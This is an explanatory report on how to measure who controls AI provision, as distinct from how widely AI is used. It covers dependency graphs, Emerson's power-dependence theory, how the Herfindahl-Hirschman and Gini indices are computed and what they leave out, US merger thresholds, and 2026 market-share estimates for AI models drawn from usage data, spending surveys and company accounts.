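# Measuring who controls AI provision, as distinct from how widely AI is used

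## Why the number of users says little about who controls AI

The concentration of AI provision is the degree to which a few organisations supply the AI that everyone else uses. Adoption is how many people or firms use AI, whoever supplies it. Neither determines the other. Almost everyone in a country might use AI that three companies supply, and in principle a small group of enthusiasts might divide their use among hundreds of suppliers.

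People who study concentration mostly want to know who controls AI, meaning who can set the terms of others' access to it, change what they get, or cut them off. Control is harder to measure than the number of users, so researchers use several partial measures: market shares, shares of computing power, maps of who relies on whom, tests of how easily a customer could switch, and records of who holds the votes inside a company.

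### From the chip to the user

Suppose a clerk at a law firm pastes a contract into a review program and gets back a list of risky clauses. The clerk is the user, and the company that sells the program supplies the application. That company probably has no model of its own, so it passes the contract to a host, the organisation that runs a model for customers. The developer, which trained the model, may be the host or a different organisation. Both need many computers, which they often rent from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Those computers contain chips that a firm like Nvidia designed and a firm like TSMC manufactured.

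"Provider" loosely means any organisation that supplies AI to others, whether as a developer, host or cloud company. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, and the industry usually measures it in tokens, which are pieces of text. A common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Analysts use it to add up chips of different makes and ages.

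A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so customers who need one have few suppliers to choose from. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run. Any host with enough hardware can offer it, and the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model decides who else, if anyone, may host it.

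*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents AI provision as a dependency graph, with arrows from each supplier to the organisations that rely on it. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The word "chain" is slightly misleading, because one organisation can have several roles and some arrows form loops. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. When one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, none of them is clearly upstream.

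One model can also supply many products. In *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) expected most AI products to be built on other companies' models, because this is much cheaper than training a model. They expected downstream growth whatever happened in the upstream market, where they could not rule out a monopoly or an oligopoly. If they were right, AI products could boom without any change in the number of model developers.

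### What an adoption rate leaves out

An adoption rate is the number of users divided by the population. Firms' purchases of AI can be recorded in a table with a row for every firm and a column for every provider, where each cell holds what that firm buys from that provider. The adoption rate is the share of rows with at least one entry. It is the same whichever columns the entries are in, so it does not show which providers the firms buy from.

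If a thousand firms all use AI, adoption is 100% whether one company serves them all or fifty companies serve twenty firms each. But if one company shuts down, a thousand firms lose their AI in the first case and twenty do in the second. In a third case, the fifty companies sell applications that all run on the same developer's model. Adoption is still 100% and there are still fifty sellers, but if the developer stops supplying the model, all thousand firms lose their AI.

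Real adoption figures have the same gap, and they also vary a good deal. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, cites a Goldman Sachs tracker that draws on the survey and reports that the share had reached 25.0% of establishments by December 2026, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Older figures are not comparable because the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, and has since asked about AI in any business function.

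Measuring AI adoption by employment instead of by firms changes the result more than a year of growth might. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment, because the average firm with AI had a little over twice the staff of the average firm without it. The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. According to its running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. US workplace adoption can therefore be accurately reported as 16% or 53%, depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Frequent users also told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, as Kemp (2026) reported in November in *How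 AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. None of these percentages shows which companies supply the AI. Spending records, such as those behind card company Ramp's business adoption figures, do at least show whom a firm pays.

More than a billion people worldwide use AI, and the headline figures at this scale identify the supplier. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Google's chief executive announced that the Gemini assistant had passed one billion monthly users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. These figures can be mistaken for a measure of control because each pairs a company with a very large number.

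The figures of a billion users each for OpenAI and Google are weaker evidence of control than they appear. The companies count differently. OpenAI includes users of ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and a workplace product, while Google counts people who use the Gemini app across its ecosystem. A larger problem is that the figures don't show how many people use both companies' products. If the two groups are mostly the same people, most of them already have a second provider, and neither company could do them much harm by withdrawing. If hardly anyone is in both groups, each company has a billion users who would need to find another provider if it withdrew. Economists call buying from several providers at once multi-homing, and it appears in the grid as a row with more than one filled cell.

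### Control as the other side's dependence

A user total is also the wrong kind of quantity for measuring control, because power belongs to a relation between two parties. The sociologist Richard Emerson made this argument in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected that his colleagues treated power as an attribute of a person or group and then ranked people by it. Calling someone powerful is empty, he argued, unless one specifies over whom they have power.

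Emerson built the definition out of dependence. The dependence of A on B goes up with how much A wants the things that B can help A get. It goes down with how readily A can get them elsewhere, and the cost of going elsewhere counts. Power is then the amount of resistance on one side that the other could overcome, and Emerson's premise is that the two are equal:

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Emerson gives the example of a home builder who needs a loan. The lender's power over the builder grows with how much the builder wants the house and shrinks with the number of other agencies willing to lend. An AI provider's power over a customer likewise depends on how badly the customer needs the AI and what else the customer could use. The second factor is substitutability, meaning how well, how fast and at what cost a user can replace a provider.

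Emerson's equation does not include the number of customers a provider has. A company with a dozen customers who cannot leave has far more power over each of them than a company has over any one of a billion users who could leave in an afternoon. User numbers are still useful because they give the number of relations, and weak power over a billion people may well deserve more attention than strong power over twelve. But Emerson was suspicious of "generalized power" that is not tied to a particular relation, and his theory has no rule for adding relations up, so anyone who wants one figure for a whole society has to supply their own rule.

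Power in Emerson's sense is also a potential, which shows only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. A provider that has never cut anyone off may still be able to, so a count of past incidents would understate control. Dependence can also be mutual. A developer that rents most of its computers from one cloud company depends on that company, which may in turn depend on the developer for much of its revenue. Emerson called the difference between the two dependences the power advantage. When it is zero, neither side dominates, though each may still have great power over the other.

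Cen and colleagues' 2023 essay lists what a provider could do with such power in a concentrated upstream market. It could raise prices until it had taken its customers' profits, favour some customers over others, launch a rival to a customer's own product, or push legal liability downstream through non-negotiable terms. These were forecasts, but two other items on the list had already happened when the essay was written. Developers had changed models without documenting the change, which can break products built on them, and OpenAI had withdrawn its original Codex model.

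Emerson derived four ways for the weaker party to improve its position: it can want the thing less, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or band together with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. For buyers of AI, finding other sources is usually the practical option, and something like it was under way in the summer of 2026. BNN Bloomberg reported that many businesses, faced with soaring bills for AI agents, were turning to cheaper and less sophisticated models, including open-source ones from China. OpenAI cut the price of its budget model, Luna, by 80% the day before it announced its billion users. Falling costs may explain some of that cut, but one would not expect it from a company whose customers had no alternatives.

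### Four things a measure might capture

"Who controls AI provision?" runs together at least four questions, and each has its own measures.

| What a measure captures | The question | Measures that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | Whose products do customers buy, and how much of them? | Market shares of models, inference, clouds and chips; concentration indices such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares |
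| Ownership of assets | Who owns the machines that AI runs on? | Shares of computing power, with owners and users of the chips counted separately |
| Ability to withhold | Who would be stuck if this provider stopped? | Dependency graphs; the questions financial regulators put to firms about their suppliers; tests of how replaceable a provider is |
| Authority over decisions | Who can give the provider orders? | Shareholdings, voting rights and contracts |

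In the grid, a provider's share of sales is its column total. Blanking out the column and checking which rows could be refilled from another shows the provider's ability to withhold. The other two need facts that are not in the grid, about who controls the provider named at the top of each column.

The four measures can easily give different results. The developer of a popular open-weight model might account for a large share of all tokens and still be unable to take the model away from anyone, though it could withhold the next version. A cloud company may own a hall of chips while a developer that has leased them for years makes the daily decisions about their use. The maker of a cheap specialised component can receive a trivial share of the money in AI and still be able to halt everyone downstream. Two providers with the same controlling shareholder count as two firms when measuring sales,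 but arguably as one when measuring authority. Emerson expected such differences, since a single theoretical concept can have many working definitions and there is no reason to insist that their results correlate.

The same question arises in a debate about what advanced AI will be like. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed thinking of it as comprehensive AI services, many systems that each perform tasks, rather than as one mind with its own goals. The automated development of new services would do what other writers expect a general intelligence to do. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this was an argument about how lumpy tasks are, and compared it with the familiar fear that a few big firms will coordinate in private. The lumpiness of tasks is independent of the concentration of firms. Ten thousand separate services could run on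 two developers' models in three companies' data centres, and a user who saw only the services would not know this.

Measures of concentration cannot show whether concentration is bad. *All Watched Over (2026)*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that concentrated power could be the "default path", because more intelligence takes ever more computing power, data and electricity, and few parties can afford the largest systems. The essay treats this as a worry. Others see an advantage in narrow supply: a regulator can inspect five developers more easily than five hundred, and a provider that serves a would-be criminal can close the account. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that centralised access can look reasonable to anyone who takes misuse seriously, but rejects it because it lets a handful of private companies decide who may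 work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. The two sides could agree on the market shares and still disagree about whether anyone can make the few providers behave. By Emerson's reasoning, that depends partly on how much the overseers rely on those providers, since a government that runs its offices on one company's models is in a poor position to threaten that company.

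## How a concentration index is computed and what it leaves out

A concentration index combines the shares of all the firms in a market into a single number. Analysts can compute it in several ways. Suppose five hosts sell all the inference in a small country, with 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the revenue.

The simplest index is the k-firm concentration ratio, the combined share of the k largest firms. The two-firm ratio here is 70% and the four-firm ratio is 95%. The ratio needs data only on the largest firms, but it is the same however those firms divide their combined share. The Conversable Economist blog post *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) compares two industries. In the first, one firm has 50% of the market and three have 10% each. In the second, four firms have 20% each. The four-firm ratio is 80% in both, though only the first has a dominant firm.

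The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) avoids this by squaring every share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

For the five hosts, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. The largest host is eight times the size of the smallest and contributes 64 times as much to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is 3.5 here, so the market is as concentrated as one with that many hosts of equal size.

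When shares are written as fractions, the sum of their squares is the probability that two dollars of revenue picked at random went to the same host. In the invented market, that probability is 28.5%. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) traces this interpretation to ecology. In 1949 the statistician Edward Simpson proposed the same sum to measure the diversity of species in a habitat, where it is the probability that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species.

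The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, works differently. Line the firms up from smallest to largest and plot the cumulative share of revenue against the cumulative share of firms. If all firms are equal, the plot is a straight diagonal; otherwise it sags below. The Gini is the area between the diagonal and the sagging curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. With N firms ranked from the smallest (i = 1) to the largest (i = N), and shares in percent, this comes to

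Gini = 2(1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + N·s_N) / 100N − (N + 1)/N

The sum in brackets is 390 for the five hosts, so the Gini is 780/500 − 6/5 = 0.36.

A hundred tiny hosts then enter and take 0.1% of the revenue each, leaving the original five with 90% of the total and the same relative sizes.

| Measure | Five hosts | After a hundred tiny hosts enter |
|---|---|---|
| Two-firm ratio | 70% | 63% |
| HHI | 2,850 | 2,310 |
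| Effective number of firms | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.87 |

The market has become less concentrated according to the HHI and far more unequal according to the Gini, and both measures are correct. The HHI equals 10,000 divided by the number of firms, plus the sum of the squared gaps between each firm's share and the average share. With the entry, the first part fell from 2,000 to 95 because there are now many firms, and the second rose from 850 to 2,214 because most of them are much smaller than the leaders. The Gini reflects only the unevenness of the shares. It is zero for a thousand equal firms and also for a monopoly, which makes it a poor guide to whether a few firms dominate.

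Researchers still disagree about how much weight a concentration index should give to the number of firms. In *The Anatomy of Concentration*, Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024) argue that the HHI gives too little weight to the number of firms and too much to the evenness of their shares, and that this imbalance drives the widely cited evidence that industrial employment has become more concentrated. But when Adajar and colleagues applied several concentration indices to the market for the statin Lipitor as it lost its patent protection, the indices followed very similar trends. There is usually more reason to doubt the data used to calculate an index than the choice of formula.

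### From trade dependence to antitrust

The index began as a way to study dependence between states. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how a large country could turn its smaller partners' reliance on trade into political power. He used the square root of the modern index to measure how far each country's trade was concentrated on a few markets or sources of supply. Hirschman argued that measures of inequality were inadequate because "control by the few" can arise when there are few producers, as well as when there are many of very unequal size.

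Orris Herfindahl used the sum of squared shares, without the square root, in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. Adajar and colleagues write that Herfindahl did not know of Hirschman's work, but according to Conversable Economist the dissertation mentions it in a footnote. Gideon Rosenbluth credited Herfindahl alone in a 1955 survey, and his later correction had little effect. Hirschman complained in 1964 that the index was named after either Gini, who had not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it. In 1969, Morris Adelman interpreted the reciprocal of the index as a number of equal-sized firms.

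When Hirschman's index became the antitrust index, what it measured changed along with its name. In the previous section's grid, with a row for each buyer and a column for each provider, Hirschman's index is computed from a single row and measures how one buyer's purchases divide among providers, while the antitrust index is computed from the column totals. The two can be near opposite ends of the scale. If fifty providers each serve twenty of a thousand equal customers, the market's HHI is 200, but every customer buys everything from one provider and has an index of 10,000. Hirschman's original use is arguably the closer fit for a study of control, though it requires customer-level records that few outsiders have.

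### What the merger thresholds are for

The familiar cut-offs come from US merger guidelines, in which the competition agencies explain when they are likely to object to a merger. Two firms with shares a and b contribute a² + b² to the HHI before they merge and (a + b)² afterwards, so the merger raises the index by 2ab. If the 15% and 5% hosts in the original five-host market merged, the HHI would rise by 150, to 3,000.

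In 2010 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classed markets with an HHI above 2,500 as highly concentrated. They presumed that a merger would enhance market power if it raised the HHI by more than 200 and left it above 2,500, so the merger of the two hosts would have drawn scrutiny but no presumption. The 2023 guidelines are stricter. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, and the agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the HHI above that level and raises it by more than 100. They would presume the merger of the two hosts illegal unless the hosts could rebut the presumption. The same presumption applies if the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100.

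The lower threshold dates from 1982, and the agencies returned to it in 2023 because they thought it better reflected the law and the risks. Measured in effective firms, the change moved the threshold from 4 to about 5.6. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines. Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's note, reports that the Federal Trade Commission's chairman cited the need for stability. After the tiny hosts enter, the invented market has an index of 2,310, which makes it moderately concentrated under the 2010 guidelines and highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

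These thresholds sort mergers for closer examination, and they combine the level of concentration with the change a merger would cause. They don't apply to a firm that reaches 80% of a market by winning customers, because there is no merger to examine. Anyone who calls an AI market "highly concentrated" because its HHI exceeds 1,800 is using only the first half of the test. The agencies wrote in 2010 that the thresholds were not "a rigid screen", and *Concentration and Market Shares*, a section of their 1990s guidelines, warned that the divisions suggest more precision than the available tools allow. Cases just above and just below a line raise comparable issues.

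### Four choices that move the result

Suppose that only the two largest of the five hosts offer a frontier model, and that some customers will accept only a frontier model. For those customers, the market has two firms, with shares of 57% and 43%, and its HHI is about 5,100 instead of 2,850. Whether this narrower market is the right one to measure depends on what customers would do if its prices rose.

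The agencies imagine a single firm selling every product in the proposed market. If that firm would profitably impose a small, lasting price rise, usually 5%, the market is broad enough. In a 2010 Department of Justice example, two products each sell 1,200 units at $100 and cost $60 per unit to make. Raising one product's price by a dollar loses it 30 sales, 10 to the other product and 20 to products outside the pair. A firm that owned both and raised both prices by x dollars would lose only the sales that go outside the pair, and would earn (40 + x)(1,200 − 20x) on each product. This profit is greatest at x = 10, a 10% rise, so the pair counts as a market even though two-thirds of the sales that either product would lose by raising its price alone go to products outside it.

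Defining the market too broadly is just as misleading. Two leading motorcycle brands have tiny shares of a market that includes cars, though each may be the other's closest rival. The geographic area chosen also affects measured concentration. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues' finding that concentration in US product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally.

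The choice of denominator can change how the firms rank. Agencies normally use revenue, but they may prefer units when a cheap product can replace an expensive one, or capacity when the products are nearly identical and competition depends on who could expand. In markets with long contracts or high switching costs, revenue from recently won customers may be a better measure. Suppose the smallest of the five hosts charges a tenth of what the others charge per token. It has 5% of the revenue but 34% of the tokens, which makes it the largest host by tokens. The HHI only falls from 2,850 to about 2,530. The index doesn't record which firm holds which share, so its value can be similar under two denominators even when a different firm leads under each.

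Published figures often group the smaller firms together as "other". Suppose a report on some other market lists firms in order of size, names three with 25%, 15% and 10%, and gives the remaining 50% as "other". The named firms contribute 625 + 225 + 100 = 950. If the rest consists of many tiny firms, it adds almost nothing, so 950 is the lower bound. Because the report lists firms by size, no unnamed firm can be larger than the smallest named one, which has 10%. Moving share from a smaller firm to a larger one always raises the sum of squares, so the upper bound comes from making the unnamed firms as large as possible. That gives five firms of 10%, which add 500. The true HHI therefore lies between 950 and 1,450. Treating "other" as a single firm would wrongly add 50², for a total of 3,450.

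If R is the combined share of the firms grouped as "other" and m is the smallest named share, the unnamed firms add at most R × m to the index. With R = 10 and m = 2, that is only 20 points, which is why the agencies tolerate missing data on small firms. Such gaps are a bigger problem for the Gini coefficient, which depends heavily on the number of small firms.

Computing the index also requires deciding which legally separate bodies count as one firm. A subsidiary plainly belongs with its parent, but a developer in which a cloud company holds a large minority stake is a harder case. Under the merger formula, treating the 40% and 30% hosts as one firm adds 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400 points and raises the HHI from 2,850 to 5,250. If the two were only partly tied, the appropriate figure would lie somewhere in that range, and market shares alone don't determine where.

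Every blockchain transaction is public, so blockchain data give an unusually clean test of how much such choices matter. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, studied holdings of UNI, a token that carries votes over the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap. They varied which holders they counted, which types of address they left out, the period over which they added up flows, and whether they treated several addresses belonging to one entity as one holder or many. The HHI ranged from 109 to 2,336, or from about 92 effective holders to about four, and they considered every version defensible. The Gini moved by less than 0.003, because holdings were extremely unequal in every version. They also had to withdraw a finding from a draft because their program had overwritten repeated transfers between two addresses instead of adding them up, which discarded about 85% of the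 volume. They recommend reporting a range, with the choices behind it, instead of a single figure.

### Concentration and market power

Even if an analyst makes all these choices well, many economists would still object to treating the result as a measure of market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level.

There is a theoretical link between the two. Assume that firms sell an identical product at one price, and that each chooses its output taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Then, with the HHI written as a fraction,

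profits before fixed costs / revenue = HHI / elasticity of demand

where the elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an HHI of 0.285 and an elasticity of 2, profits before fixed costs would be about 14% of revenue. Hosts that run the same open-weight model might come near these assumptions, but developers whose models differ in quality and price do not. There is also a difficulty with the profits themselves. As Adajar and colleagues point out, where fixed costs are large and each extra unit is cheap, as with many digital products, even competing firms must charge well above the cost of the extra unit to break even. Training a model is a cost of just this kind.

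Three papers from 2019, which Akimitsu summarises, develop the objection further. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton warn against reviving an old style of economics that inferred market power directly from concentration, and call for studies of particular industries instead. Syverson stresses that the conclusions depend on how one defines and measures market power, and that estimates of markups from company accounts have their own weaknesses. Shapiro argues that a broad national figure may not match any market in which firms actually compete, and that even in a well-defined market concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers. Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, similarly argues that one would expect concentration to rise if competition weakened, but also if it strengthened and better firms were winning. Merger practice allows for this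 to some extent. The agencies wrote in 2010 that a highly concentrated market can be very competitive if shares fluctuate a lot over short periods as firms respond to one another's offers. A single year's HHI does not measure these fluctuations.

Akimitsu replies that an index is informative when products outside the market are hard to substitute for those inside it. On this view, the dispute is mostly about markets defined too broadly, and it is already settled for inputs such as the most advanced chipmaking machines, because chipmakers have no substitute for them. A high index for these machines indicates a real bottleneck.

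This seems right for such inputs, but it depends on knowing that substitutes are scarce, which has to be learned from engineers and customers. It also carries over badly to AI models, because products at the same stage of the supply chain may be poor substitutes for one another and so not form a single market. Akimitsu's low figure for model usage, about 1,150, treats a dozen providers' models as one market, but a customer who needs a frontier model can choose from only some of them. Defining a market broadly can make the index misleadingly low, so the economists' caution also applies to low figures.

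The objection is weaker against a study of control than against a study of prices. A provider that won 80% of a market by being cheaper and better has done nothing wrong, and its prices may be low. It can still change its terms or close accounts, and by Emerson's reasoning its power to do so depends on where its customers could go instead.

### What market shares cannot show

Every index above takes shares as its only input, so two markets with the same shares get the same result. For example, two markets could both have an HHI of 2,850 even though switching is much easier in one of them. In that market, customers of the 40% host can move to another in an afternoon, and a company outside the market has idle machines and could start selling next week. In the other, moving takes a year and no company is waiting to enter. The agencies can partly correct for potential entrants by assigning them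 projected shares, but they then have to make the judgement about substitutes before they compute the index.

A concentration index also describes only the layer at which shares were measured. If the fifty companies whose applications all run on one developer's model are equal in size, their HHI is 200, while that of the layer above them is 10,000. Averaging the two numbers would not help, because the fifty companies are exposed to the developer whatever the average is. Akimitsu cites supply-chain research which finds that measured exposure to foreign shocks understates true exposure because links further upstream are easy to overlook.

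The index also leaves out common ownership. If one investor controlled all five hosts, the HHI calculated from their separate revenues would still be 2,850. An analyst who knew about the shared control and counted the hosts as one firm would get 10,000.

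## Market shares of models and inference

Two estimates from 2026 disagree about whether the market for AI models is concentrated. Akimitsu calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,149 for model usage on 20 July, using token counts from OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. This index is a lower bound because Akimitsu left out the squares of the smallest developers' shares. The largest developer had 19% of the tokens, and no other reached 16%. A market of about nine equal firms would have the same index, and US agencies would not call it highly concentrated.

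The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures looked at money instead. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software sends requests to another company's model. Anthropic gets 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Those three shares alone give

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The other 5% can add at most 25 points, and only if a single firm has all of it. The HHI is therefore between 4,067 and 4,092, equivalent to about two and a half firms of equal size.

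### Why tokens and spending disagree

OpenRouter is an aggregator that lets a programmer connect an app once, send each request to any model on its list, and get a single bill. It publishes token counts by model, which few other companies do, so researchers rely heavily on its data. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected these figures over time and compared some of them with records from Microsoft Azure. They describe OpenRouter's customers as mainly app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens in their data, and role-play for about 15%.

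OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's model service handled in one quarter of that year. Menlo Ventures' figures imply that OpenRouter was handling more than 160 trillion tokens a week by the autumn of 2026. The same survey puts businesses' use of open-weight models at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). If that is 19% of all the tokens businesses use, as Menlo estimates, OpenRouter's traffic would equal about 5% of the total.

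OpenRouter's sample is small and probably unrepresentative. A company that has settled on Claude, Anthropic's model, can buy it directly and avoid OpenRouter's 5.5% charge on credits. The charge is easier to justify for a company that wants to compare models or switch whenever a cheaper one appears. OpenRouter therefore probably attracts the customers who depend least on any one developer, so a low concentration index among them is weak evidence about everyone else.

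Prices explain another part of the gap. In Menlo's estimates, open-weight models process 19% of businesses' tokens but receive 4% of the spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, every 100 million tokens businesses use would include $2.47 of spending on open-weight models and $56.70 on closed ones, giving open-weight models 4.2% of the total. The price difference therefore accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy between their token and spending shares.

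The same prices allow a rough estimate of how much cheap open-weight models contribute to the gap between the two indices. If all closed models cost the same per token, counting tokens instead of dollars would cut Anthropic's share from 55% to about 46% and OpenAI's from 31% to about 26%. The 19% for open-weight models would be split among Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and several smaller rivals. The HHI would fall from about 4,070 to about 3,050, closing roughly a third of the gap to Akimitsu's figure. The rest must come from price differences among closed models and from differences between the customers. On OpenRouter in July, Chinese open-weight models alone had about 66% of usage.

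Tokens are also an uneven unit, because a model that reasons at length before it answers uses far more tokens on the same question. Menlo reports that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, so a token share there mostly reflects which models people choose for agents.

Market shares also depend on when they are measured. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point during 2025. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had held 20% of usage four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Open-weight models stayed below 30% of tokens throughout the year, so their large share in July 2026 was recent and may not last. Turnover among models overstates turnover among developers, because some customers switch between models from the same developer. A new model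 in Anthropic's Sonnet series, for example, took its customers mainly from older Sonnet models.

### How far to trust the spending figures

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) points out that the firm also invests in OpenRouter. It therefore has a financial interest in the companies behind both estimates, and a reason to favor a survey in which Anthropic leads. That does not make the survey wrong, but it is a reason to examine the method closely.

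The polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 US business decision-makers between 8 and 26 September 2026. Together they were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网. Menlo combined their answers with modelled estimates and expressed revenue as an annual rate. Average spending in the survey rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level, while the median rose to only 2.2 times, according to Campus Technology. A few very large spenders must account for much of the difference, and their choice of developer will largely determine any market shares calculated from total spending.

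Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at very large companies, according to The Decoder. It put OpenAI's share of their companies' spending on models at about 56%. For 2026, the executives expected 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google. Menlo's figures for 2025 were 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. In each survey, the leader was a company the investor had backed. Differences in scope could also explain the results, because a16z asked only very large companies and Menlo measured only API spending, not all spending on models.

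The disagreement between a16z and Menlo about who leads matters less for a study of concentration, because both sets of shares put the HHI far above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The shares expected by the executives a16z surveyed give an HHI of at least 3,457, and Menlo's shares for 2025 give at least 2,770.

Company accounts provide a firmer check on the ranking. Anthropic's IPO prospectus reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). An update on 10 November put the third quarter alone at $16.956 billion, according to a Chinese technology report (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). OpenAI has published no such filing. It told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*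 (2026), and its finance chief has said that about half came from businesses.

Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, close to the ratio of their API shares in Menlo's survey. It was 3.4 times the half of OpenAI's revenue that came from businesses, though Anthropic also sells to individuals. Anthropic seems to lead among business customers, and Menlo's survey may understate that lead.

Menlo's totals are harder to reconcile with the accounts. Menlo estimates that businesses pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined $122.7 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue plus half of OpenAI's comes to about $88 billion when annualized. Google and growth within the quarter would have to account for the other $35 billion. That is possible, but a lot to expect when Google has only 9% of API spending.

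Revenue in developers' accounts is hard to compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and a developer can record such a sale at the full price or after the cloud company's cut, so two developers that follow different rules will report different revenue from identical sales. A developer's market share also depends on which total its revenue is divided by. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited totals for 2025, from Menlo's $37 billion for US businesses' spending on generative AI to the research company Gartner's estimate of $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A company with revenue of $5 billion has 14% of the smaller total and 0.3% of the larger.

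### Paying customers, and who the large ones are

The card company Ramp can see what its US business customers buy without asking them. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8% of them paid for AI in October 2026. Anthropic was paid by 44.8%, OpenAI by 40.6%, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

These percentages can't go into an HHI, because one business can appear under several developers. They do show how much the customer bases overlap. Even if every business that pays for AI pays Anthropic or OpenAI, the share that pays both must be at least

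44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6%

Among businesses on Ramp, 70% of those that pay OpenAI also pay its largest rival. Businesses that pay both make up half of those that pay for any AI. Both shares are higher if some businesses pay only other suppliers.

A firm with accounts at two AI providers may not be ready to switch between them. In Azure's records up to mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their usage to one of them, which looks more like experimentation than a working backup. This is compatible with Ramp's finding, since Demirer and colleagues counted models and Ramp counts companies. A firm may keep a second subscription for one department or for occasional tests while running all its important work on its first choice.

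Ramp's data also have gaps. Its customers are not a random sample of US businesses, and a payment record identifies the company that sent the bill. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, and one that gets AI as part of its office software may seem to be buying only office software.

Kharazian also finds that, in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, which matters more for control. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in the top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

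When spending is this uneven, a spending index describes the choices of a small minority. Suppose the top 1% of businesses account for 80% of a market and all buy from one developer, while the other 99% divide their purchases evenly among fifty. The HHI is about 6,500 for the whole market but 200 among the 99%. The reverse could also happen if a few large buyers spread their spending widely while many small ones all used the same developer. Uneven spending is also a problem for surveys like Menlo's. If its 400 respondents had been a random sample of businesses like Ramp's, four of them would have accounted for about 80% of the money, and the result could have moved by 20 percentage points if one of those four had changed supplier.

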